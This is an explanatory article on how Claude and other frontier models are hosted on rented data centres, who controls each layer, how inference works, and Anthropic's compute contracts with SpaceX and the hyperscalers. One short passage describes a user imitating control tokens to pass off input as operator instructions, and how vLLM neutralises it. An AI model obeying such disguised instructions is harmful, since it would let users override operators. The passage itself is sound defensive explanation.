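# Frontier AI Models on Rented Hardware: Cloud Hosting and Who Controls Deployment

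## What does it mean for a model to run on someone else's hardware?

A model runs on someone else's hardware when one company makes the model and another owns the machines that compute its answers. This arrangement is now common in the AI industry, and the claim that "Claude runs on Elon Musk's hardware" refers to it. Claude is a family of AI models made by Anthropic. Musk runs SpaceX, which makes rockets and, since acquiring his AI laboratory xAI, also owns large AI data centres. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the capacity of one of these data centres.

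Saying that Claude runs on SpaceX's machines can suggest several different things. Only some of Claude's computing happens there, since Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* also lists agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the data centre company Fluidstack. The statement might also be taken to mean that SpaceX has a copy of Claude and could run it for its own purposes, or that Musk could switch Claude off, read what people type into it, or forbid some uses of it. These are separate claims, and showing that one is true doesn't establish whether the others are.

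### Models and machines

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It calculates each prediction using a very large set of numbers. The company that makes the model, its developer, sets these numbers through training, which means running enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, uses "parameters" for all of the learned numbers and "weights" for a subset of them, but in ordinary usage "weights" means all of them.

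A model's weights are data, so they are easy to copy. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, and the original holder loses nothing that would reveal the copying. Some developers publish their weights; USCC gives DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss as examples of such open models. Claude is a closed model, which means its developer keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. Hardware ownership raises the hardest questions about control for closed models, because the developer has to put weights it wants to keep secret on a machine that belongs to someone else.

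A model "running on" hardware can refer to training or to inference, which is using the finished model to answer requests, though people usually mean inference. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes training as a job for thousands of chips working in step at one place, which makes it very hard to move. Inference runs around the clock, and a developer can replicate it at several sites as long as they are close enough to users to respond quickly. A developer can therefore spread inference across several suppliers more easily than it can split up a training run.

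Both activities need accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic that can do many more calculations at once than an ordinary processor. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for drawing images. Google has its own design, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has one called Trainium. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes a node as a single computer, often with several accelerators; a cluster as a group of linked nodes that can share a task; and a data centre as the facility that houses clusters and supplies what they need to work. The paper is about data centres with tens of thousands of accelerators. Colossus 1, the SpaceX site that Anthropic rents, has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs of several types, according to xAI, and draws on more than 300 megawatts of power.

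Developers rent because facilities of that size have a very high upfront cost, and a company that runs many of them can run each one more cheaply. A compute provider is a company that gives others access to accelerators in data centres it owns or operates. The largest general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Newer firms that mainly rent out accelerators for AI, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds.

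### The layers, from the ground up

A request to a model passes through or depends on at least seven layers, so the "hardware" is not a single object with a single owner. The company that owns a layer often has another company run it.

| Layer | What it provides | Who may own it | Who may operate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and land | Electricity, water, a site | A utility, a property company, a compute provider | A utility, or a firm that runs generators on the site |
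| Building | Shell, cooling, wiring, physical security | An investment fund, a data centre company, a hyperscaler | The owner, or a contractor |
| Chips | Accelerators, their servers and the network between them | A compute provider, a financing company, the developer | A compute provider, or a contractor working for the developer |
| Cloud software | Tools that assign machines to customers, start jobs and trace faults | A compute provider, with the developer's own software on top | The same companies, each for its own part |
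| Weights | The trained model | The developer | The developer, or a cloud company with the developer's permission |
| Developer's interface | The app or API that takes in requests and returns answers | The developer | The developer, or a cloud company that offers its own version |
| Customer's product | A service built on the model, such as a shop's chatbot | The developer's customer | The customer, often on yet another rented machine |

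The lowest layers supply the electricity and cooling that chips need to run. Cruzes puts the limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, a density that GPU clusters now commonly exceed, so the buildings that house them need liquid cooling. Companies can contract for these layers separately from the chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) draws on the documents that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Some of the company's power and data centre arrangements have initial terms of 20 years, while its leases of equipment from the chip company Broadcom run for five. The power contract will outlast several generations of chips, and the power supplier need not be connected to the chip supplier.

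Data centre buildings often belong to investors with no AI business of their own. In August 2026, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a venture to develop and operate data centres and lease them out, with Anthropic as the main tenant. Funds managed by Macquarie will own the venture with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

Chip ownership can be even harder to trace. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports a simple case in which SpaceX owns the GPUs it rents to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, uses several companies' filings to piece together a more complicated one: a financing company bought Google-designed chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic, while Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt. Calling these chips "Google's hardware" would misidentify their owner.

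Cloud software is divided differently between the compute provider and the developer. The provider's tools grant and revoke access to machines, monitor hardware performance and help engineers find faults. The developer may run its own software on top of these tools. Anthropic has built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", which, as Forlini explains, assigns jobs to chips across several clouds. Anthropic's software thus controls what happens on the machines that the provider's software lets it reach.

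A data centre's location appears to be a poor guide to who runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, using public sources up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment. These figures are rough because the researchers found no operator for 53% of the projects. They also counted a company as an operator if it either ran the site or provided cloud services there, although different firms can fill those two roles.

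### Four ways to host a model

Developers and compute providers combine these layers in four main ways.

In an ordinary shared cloud, many customers use one provider's data centres, and the provider's software keeps them apart. The developer rents machines, loads its own software and weights onto them, and gives them back when it has finished, an arrangement known as infrastructure as a service. The provider and customer divide responsibility for security by layer, as Heim and colleagues describe. The provider guards the premises, updates the low-level software built into the hardware and protects the network, while the customer looks after its own data, staff and rules about who may log in.

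A single-tenant lease gives one customer all the capacity of a cluster or site. No other customer's programs run there, and the customer can plan around a known number of chips. Anthropic's agreement to use all of Colossus 1 fits this description, though "lease" may not be the right legal term, since SpaceX's share-sale filing, quoted in Willison (2026), calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements". Exclusive use does not make the customer the owner of the machines, and it does not by itself show whose engineers maintain them.

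With a managed model platform, the cloud company offers the developer's model to the public as part of its own service. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, for example, has its account with Amazon, pays Amazon and sends its requests to a service that Amazon runs. The bank gets answers from a model that is already there, whereas a customer in the shared cloud gets machines and decides what to run on them. Heim and colleagues leave managed platforms out of their definition of compute provision for that reason. Anthropic has also announced that its own Claude Platform will be available inside Amazon's cloud, with the same account and billing as Amazon's other services. "Claude on Amazon" may therefore mean that Anthropic rents Amazon's machines, that Amazon sells access to Claude through Bedrock, or that Amazon's customers reach Anthropic's own platform through their Amazon accounts.

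In the remaining arrangement, the developer runs the model at a site it owns or leases. Google, which designs chips, owns data centres and makes the Gemini models, can keep most of the layers within one company. Anthropic is moving some way in that direction under a programme called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as "essentially standing up its own data centers", though little of this is its property in the usual sense. Partners will find the land, secure the power, provide the buildings and manage them from day to day, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years before interest. According to accounts cited by Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had yet to begin. Anthropic gets a site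 dedicated to its needs and chooses what goes into it, so it can commit to a building early and pick the chips later.

A large developer uses several of these arrangements at once, so two people who ask the same model the same question a minute apart may get answers from machines with different owners, run under different contracts.

### Four powers

"Control" over a model, like "hardware", has several parts: the power to supply or withhold capacity, to see or copy, to alter, and to set the rules of use. Each has a legal side and a practical side. Cruzes, who writes mainly about the independence of countries and regions, separates formal ownership and legal compliance from the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out. Richardson and colleagues make a similar point about governments: a legal claim over a data centre gives a government control only if it can enforce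 the claim or the company cooperates. Similarly, a contract between companies may forbid something that an engineer with physical access could easily do, or grant a right that its holder has no technical means to exercise.

By supplying or withholding capacity, a cloud provider decides how many machines a model has to run on, when they become available and whether they stay available. The extreme case is cutting a customer off, but Heim and colleagues also list milder measures, such as shutting down a single job or reducing the customer's resources. Delivering machines late also limits capacity. None of this requires any knowledge of the model, because these measures work the same way whatever the machines are running.

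The power to see or copy covers three kinds of information, which differ considerably in sensitivity. The first is usage records, which show how many chips a customer is using, for how long and in what pattern. Heim and colleagues judge that these records alone are probably enough to tell large-scale training from large-scale inference and to estimate the amount of computing involved, but identifying the data used in a training run requires access to the customer's code or data. The second is the content of requests and answers, which may include a company's secrets or a patient's symptoms. The third is the model's weights, a copy of which remains useful after the contract ends and the host loses access to requests.

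Altering a model means making it behave differently from how its developer intended. Someone could do this directly by changing the weights, or indirectly by rewriting the standing instructions that accompany each request, removing a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or secretly substituting a cheaper model. Altering and copying require different kinds of access. A thief with a copy of the weights can modify that copy without affecting the answers that the developer's customers receive.

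Setting the rules of use means deciding who may use a model and for what. Rules can come from several layers, because the shop with the chatbot, the developer, the cloud company and the owner of the building may each have their own terms. A use has to satisfy all of them, so the strictest rule on each point applies. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers could add requirements about safe AI development to their terms of service. Enforcing such rules depends on the other powers. Shutting out a customer takes only the power to withhold capacity. Stopping one model while leaving the customer's other work alone also requires knowing which model is running, and according to their 2024 assessment, that means looking at the customer's code or data.

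## How does a rented data centre answer a request to a model?

Suppose a lawyer pastes a long contract into a tool built on Claude and asks which clauses let the other party cancel. The tool sends the contract and the question in one request. Software checks the account behind the request, screens the text for dangerous content, picks a group of accelerators and then splits the text into tokens. The accelerators process the tokens and produce an answer one token at a time. More software checks the answer as it appears, and the exchange may be logged.

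Which company runs these steps depends on how the customer reaches the model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares two ways to reach Claude through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. One is Bedrock, AWS's managed model platform, and the other is the newer Claude Platform on AWS (InfoQ, 2026). The table compares both with Anthropic's ordinary API.

| Step | Anthropic's API | Claude Platform on AWS | Claude in Amazon Bedrock |
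|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Anthropic | AWS checks identity and bills; Anthropic sets usage limits | AWS |
| Safety filters | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS, with classifiers that come with the model |
| Choice of site | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS, within an area the customer chooses |
| Tokens, prefill, decode | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS, using a copy of Anthropic's software |
| Checks on the answer | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
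| Logs of prompts and answers | Anthropic | Anthropic; AWS logs account activity | AWS |

In the first two columns, Anthropic runs the model itself, mostly on rented machines. When a developer delivers a model to Bedrock, by contrast, Amazon copies the developer's inference software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The developer therefore has no access to Bedrock's logs or to the prompts and answers that pass through it.

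### From the login to the first token

The account check establishes who sent the request and whether that customer has exceeded a rate limit, a cap on use over a given time. Anthropic and AWS share this job on Claude Platform on AWS, so either can refuse a customer's request.

Safety filters come next. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers, programs that sort text into categories and can decline a request before the model produces anything. The categories include help with cyberattacks, dangerous biology and the development of competing AI models. A customer can have a second Claude model try any request that the first declines. The reply names the model that answered, and later messages in the same conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour. Anthropic's restrictions still apply when Amazon runs the model. AWS lists blocking classifiers for cybersecurity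 and biology among the features of Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock. Amazon also runs its own scan for images of child sexual abuse and, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, may suspend customers who break its terms or the developer's.

Where the request then runs depends on the platform and the customer's settings. Anthropic's default, which *Data residency* calls "global", allows any available location. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS can keep the work in the United States for 10% more. *HACO* (2026) describes a choice on AWS's Bedrock between a single region, a wider geography and the whole world, and similar options on Microsoft's Azure Foundry. The company that bills the customer may not own the machine that runs the request. Anthropic warns customers of Claude Platform on AWS that their data may leave Amazon's cloud and that "inference may route to Anthropic's primary cloud".

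Within the permitted area, routing software picks a group of machines to handle the request. The least busy group is not always the best choice, because a follow-up question usually arrives with the whole earlier conversation attached, and the machines that handled the last message may still hold some of the work from processing it. *SkyWalker* (2025) and *Lodestar* (2026) both describe routers that weigh the benefit of reusing this work against the length of the queue. SkyWalker's router does this across regions, while Lodestar's learns from experience which machine in a cluster will respond best.

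Software then converts the text into tokens. Closed developers publish little about how they do this, so the clearest descriptions concern open models. vLLM is a widely used open-source serving program, and its makers' *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes how it handles Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Control tokens mark where the operator's standing instructions end and the user's words begin. vLLM treats everything the user typed as ordinary text, even if it looks like one of these markers, so a user can't pass off a message as the operator's instructions by imitating the markers.

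### Prefill and decode

The accelerators first process the whole prompt, a phase called prefill. A model has many layers, and in most designs each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the key helps determine how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value carries the information they take from it. The model uses these numbers to process every later token, so the software stores them in the accelerators' memory, in the key-value cache. Without the cache, the chips would have to recompute the keys and values of the entire contract for each new word of the answer.

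Decode then produces the answer. For each new token, the accelerators calculate a probability for each candidate and the software picks one. *LLMs in Cloud*, a survey of serving systems by Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), explains that the two phases strain the hardware differently. In prefill, the whole prompt is available at the start, so the chips can process its tokens in parallel, and speed depends mainly on how fast they calculate. In decode, each token depends on the one before, so the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again for every step and do little arithmetic with them each time. Speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. The lawyer experiences prefill as the wait before the first word and decode as the pace of the words after it.

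Engineers can speed up decode by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them all at once. In tests by the vLLM team on 16 Nvidia GPUs, this raised Kimi K3's output for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second. Predictable text benefits most. Each round of guessing and checking yielded about 4.7 tokens in coding tasks and 2.6 in creative writing.

Fetching all those weights for one user would still waste most of a chip's capacity for arithmetic. Serving software therefore combines many conversations in a batch and uses each fetched weight for all of them. A single request can keep a GPU busy during prefill, but decode needs tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to make full use of the memory bandwidth, according to *InfiniLoRA* (2026). In continuous batching, the same GPU alternates between reading new prompts and continuing existing answers. A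 long prompt, such as the lawyer's contract, can then delay everyone else's next word, as *DualScale* (2026) points out.

Many operators avoid this by giving prefill and decode separate groups of chips. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) traces the method to DistServe, a 2024 system. In March 2026, *Not All Prefills Are Equal* called it "the industry standard", with DeepSeek and Google's Gemini among its users. One of NVIDIA's published configurations for Kimi K3 splits 48 GPUs into two groups for prefill and one for decode. The drawback is that each conversation's cache has to cross the network from the prefill chips to the decode chips.

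Batching also puts unrelated users' conversations on the same chips at the same time, separated only by software. For example, when vLLM moves a cache between groups, it overwrites unused space with zeros so that data from an earlier user's request doesn't leak into the next one.

### Checking and recording the answer

Anthropic's classifiers keep running as the answer appears and can stop it midway. The customer's program should then discard the unfinished text, unless a second model has continued from it. Other software separates the answer from the model's reasoning and from any commands meant for outside tools.

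Logging on Bedrock has changed quickly. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use Anthropic's newest models there only if they agreed to send prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. With earlier models, this material had stayed inside Amazon's systems. Amazon has since replaced the arrangement and now keeps the material itself for up to 30 days and, according to AWS's *Data retention*, shares none of it with Anthropic. Automated classifiers check all traffic to these models, and Amazon's staff may read what the classifiers flag. Some customers can get an exemption, but others must agree to the review or their requests to Claude Fable 5 will fail.

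Anthropic requires monitoring for misuse, and Amazon carries it out. On Claude Platform on AWS, however, Anthropic itself handles the content, and Amazon receives only billing and identity data.

### How many conversations fit on eight chips?

Every accelerator has a fixed amount of fast memory, which must hold the model's weights and the caches of the conversations in progress. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has 1,000 GB of weights. An Nvidia H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, and a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. The weights therefore fit on one server and leave 128 GB for caches. If the cache takes 100 kB per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 10 GB, and about twelve such conversations fit at once.

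Adding a second server changes the result by far more than a factor of two, because the weights take up the same 1,000 GB as before:

| | Eight H200s | Sixteen H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 1,128 GB | 2,256 GB |
| Weights | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB |
| Left for caches | 128 GB | 1,256 GB |
| Conversations of 100,000 tokens | 12 | 125 |

The eight-chip figure is optimistic, since software needs working memory too. By default, vLLM uses only 90% of each GPU's memory, which would leave 15 GB for caches, enough for one long conversation. A real model of this size, Moonshot's Kimi K2, needs at least 16 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs to handle prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*. Storing the weights less precisely saves space. A later version, Kimi K2.6, takes about 2 TB at two bytes per parameter but only 594 GB at roughly half a byte, which fits comfortably on eight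 H200s.

The assumption of 100 kB per token is realistic, although the true figure varies widely with a model's design. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives a formula for common designs:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and a key-value head is one of several sets of keys and values that a layer stores. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head at two bytes each, which comes to 516,096 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure and compares it with about 70,000 bytes for DeepSeek-V3, which stores compressed keys and values. A bigger model does not necessarily have a bigger cache. At 128,000 tokens, the older Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters needs 105 GB, whereas DeepSeek-V2,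 with 236 billion, needs less than 9 GB.

The same example shows why servers batch requests. Each H200 can fetch 4.8 TB per second from its memory, or 38.4 TB per second for all eight. If each token requires every weight, fetching 1 TB takes 26 milliseconds, which limits one user to about 38 tokens per second. With twelve long conversations in the batch, the chips also fetch 120 GB of caches, and each step takes 29 milliseconds. Each user then gets about 34 tokens per second, but the server's total output rises from 38 to about 410. Real systems are slower than these limits, but batching still increases their total output.

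Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts per token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory, because the next token may need different experts. Mixture-of-experts models also need much larger batches, because even with 56 conversations under way, each of Kimi K3's experts handles an average of only one token per step. This is one reason why the service described in LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) was spread over 128 H200s.

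Engineers can split a model across chips in several ways. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every layer, and in pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a run of consecutive layers. One of vLLM's configurations for Kimi K2 combines the two methods. Each of two servers holds half the layers and splits each of those layers across its eight GPUs. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips.

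All of these methods require the chips to exchange results constantly, so the network between them can limit the system's speed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with ordinary data-centre links of 400 gigabits per second, communication alone would limit DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user. With the faster connections inside one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, the theoretical limit is about 1,200. A developer that rents a cluster therefore pays for its network as well as its chips, and could not replace it with the same number of GPUs scattered over several sites.

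### Moving a model to another data centre

Copying the hypothetical model's 1 TB of weights to a new site takes about 80 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second, which carries 12.5 GB per second. The software then has to load the weights into the accelerators and start up. Noor and colleagues put such "cold starts" at tens of seconds to minutes for services that had shut down completely. Conversations in progress can survive the move, since the new site can rebuild their caches by processing the text again. The short copying time would also help a thief if the host's protections failed.

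Capacity is much harder to replace, because the destination needs idle accelerators with enough memory and a fast enough network. *WANSpec* (2026) reports that the latest GPUs usually reach only a few cloud regions at first. It also measured, over three days, how long AWS took to begin answering requests in six regions. The worst-case delays were much longer in London, Virginia and Oregon than in the other three. For customers in those places, worst-case delays were shorter when requests went to another continent, apparently because queues for local machines added more delay than the distance did.

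Large providers plan for this by reserving enough machines for the world's peak demand and sending overflow from busy regions to quieter ones, as *SkyWalker* describes. This works as long as some region has spare machines. By spring 2026 Anthropic was short of computing capacity, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* described tight usage limits even for paying customers. Colossus 1 was already built, while a new large data centre would have taken years. A developer that loses a site of that size may not find enough free machines elsewhere, even if it can have its model ready to run on them within minutes.

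### Why changing chips takes engineering

The spare capacity may also be on the wrong kind of chip. The weights are the same on any chip, but the programs that multiply them are specific to the hardware. For peak speed, engineers write small routines called kernels that suit one chip's memory and circuits. In preparing Kimi K3, the vLLM team replaced several general-purpose routines with specialised ones, and one change cut a preparatory step from 870 to 34 microseconds. The team also supplies slower, portable versions for chips that the fast ones don't support. vLLM's *Kimi K3* gives separate software packages and settings for Nvidia and AMD hardware, and the Nvidia package needs a recent version of the driver, the software that controls the GPU. A model can therefore move to a new chip, but it may run slowly until engineers have tuned its kernels.

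Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips: Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7* that TPUs and Trainium made up most of the infrastructure behind Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic aims for answers of the same quality on every platform, but its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes how three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September.

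The first fault was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some short requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers Anthropic had set up for very long prompts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to load balancing. Some users got poor answers repeatedly because later messages tended to return to the same server. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. Anthropic had finished installing the fix on its own platforms and Google's by 16 September, but Bedrock did not yet have it.

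The other two faults affected TPUs. A faulty setting on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English question might get an answer with Thai characters in it. The third fault was a mismatch in numerical precision. Anthropic's models calculate the probabilities of possible next tokens as 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, converted some of them to 32 bits for speed. Different parts of the calculation then gave different results for which token was most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Engineers worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

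The workaround had been hiding a second error, in a fast but approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The error appeared or disappeared with unrelated changes, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method and worked with the compiler team on a fix.

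Only the TPU faults came from differences between chips. Anthropic blames the slow diagnosis partly on its own tests, which missed the decline that users noticed. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. But running on several platforms made the search harder, because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform. The compiler error also shows that a developer depends on the chip designer's software, whoever owns the data centre.

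Mixing generations of one company's chips causes fewer problems for inference than for training. Colossus 1 contains roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s, according to estimates from the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities cited by Tom's Hardware. In a training run across all of them, the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones at every step. Inference doesn't need this coordination across the site. Anthropic says its models occupy "tens of chips or more", so an operator can build each copy of a model from one type of GPU and let the copies run at different speeds.

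## Who owns the machines that the leading models run on?

Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the machines that run their models, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of theirs. Anthropic's contracts are better documented than OpenAI's because it had to describe them before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, cites a total of $895.4 billion in computing and infrastructure commitments from the filing as amended on 2 November.

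OpenAI has made no such filing. Bernstein, an investment research firm, has estimated the size of OpenAI's main contracts, and Yang (2026) reported the estimates in DoNews, a Chinese technology site. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed contracts, gives a figure for Meta's outside capacity. Alderson's *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026) covers Google's rental from SpaceX.

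| Developer and models | Who provides the machines | Form of contract | Size and date | Do outside providers build rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, several neoclouds, equipment lessors | Cloud contracts, some with minimum spending; leases of chips and sites | $895.4 billion in all, November 2026 | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX do |
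| OpenAI (GPT) | Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, TensorWave | Cloud contracts, mostly for five to eight years | About $710 billion with the first four, November 2026 | Microsoft and Amazon do |
| Google (Gemini) | Google itself; SpaceX | Ownership; a rental that either side can cancel after an initial period | $920 million a month to SpaceX, June 2026 | SpaceX does |
| Meta (Muse) | Meta itself; outside providers | Ownership; cloud contracts | $65.2 billion in outside contracts, November 2026 | Depends on the provider |
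| SpaceX (Grok) | SpaceX itself | Ownership | More than 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, which it rents out, May 2026 | Uses mainly its own machines |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Alibaba's own cloud business | Ownership | No comparable figure | Uses mainly its own machines |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek and its backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer | Ownership | 2,048 Nvidia GPUs to train DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | Other companies host its open models |

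Anthropic's four largest cloud suppliers all compete with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". OpenAI is somewhat less exposed because its largest supplier, Oracle, doesn't make a leading model, but Microsoft and Amazon still account for about 55% of the $710 billion.

### Anthropic's commitments by supplier

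Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay, so it owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. The SpaceX figure, by contrast, is a maximum. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic won't have to spend the full amount if the agreements end early.

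Some contracts with smaller suppliers may never take effect. According to the technology analyst Nick Patience, Anthropic may terminate a contract with the neocloud Lambda, which missed a deadline for leasing a site, and another neocloud, Nscale, has not yet found financing for its part. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention its contract with Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, but Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found it in Akamai's filings.

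| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033; Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't remedy it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029; either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036; same exit terms as Google's |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033; Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
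| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Depends on financing |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Anthropic may terminate |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Seven years |
| Equipment leases for Anthropic's own sites | $125.2 billion before interest | Five years |

The suppliers rank differently by yearly cost. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms. SpaceX alone will charge about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once it has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Anthropic may spend more than its minimums with the other three, but SpaceX could still be its most expensive supplier for a time. The SpaceX agreements are unusually easy to end.

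In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion on short-term capacity from suppliers it doesn't name. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of revenue in the same quarter from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compares the two figures in *Anthropic, Amended* but notes that neither company's filing connects them. Even if the figures describe the same payments, SpaceX's share of Claude's computing would be smaller than its share of the bill, because short-term capacity costs significantly more per unit.

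About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is conditional or can be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of this after September 2027, and some of it depends on suppliers that must first raise money, find sites or obtain permits. Raising money has become harder for neoclouds. Patience reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield around 15%, and that Nvidia, which has helped neoclouds expand, now calls its support "disciplined and selective". If the weaker suppliers fail to build, the hyperscalers and SpaceX will own a larger share of Anthropic's machines than they would if all the signed contracts were fulfilled.

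### Why the published totals differ

Press reports on Anthropic's original filing gave totals from $417 billion to $750 billion because they counted different things. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gave $417 billion for future leases of computing and infrastructure. Forlini gave $542 billion to $567 billion by adding an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for extra TPU capacity, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. That cost depends partly on how much capacity arrives, and Anthropic leaves it out of its table of commitments.

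Forlini also dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which seems to be a mistake. Global Data Center Hub reports that at that date Anthropic had $54.6 billion in purchase commitments and $50.2 billion in leases yet to begin. Most of the growth came in 2026.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, including SpaceX's "up to" amount in full, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. A widely quoted figure of $517 billion predates the filing and comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, published in September.

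The amended total is higher because it covers purchase and lease obligations of every kind, including long-term power and data centre arrangements. A further amendment on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half falls due after 2030. AIStockWire classes a much smaller sum, $441.7 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts, as non-cancelable, and Anthropic could leave some of these if the supplier broke the contract.

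### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI once depended on Microsoft for its cloud computing, but its largest contract is now with Oracle. Bernstein estimates the contracts at about $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $138 billion for Amazon and up to $22.4 billion for CoreWeave, which isn't guaranteed any of that revenue. The Microsoft commitment dates from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured.

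OpenAI continues to add suppliers. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that TensorWave, a neocloud that uses AMD's chips, agreed in November 2026 to provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years. Colossus 1 draws about two-thirds as much power.

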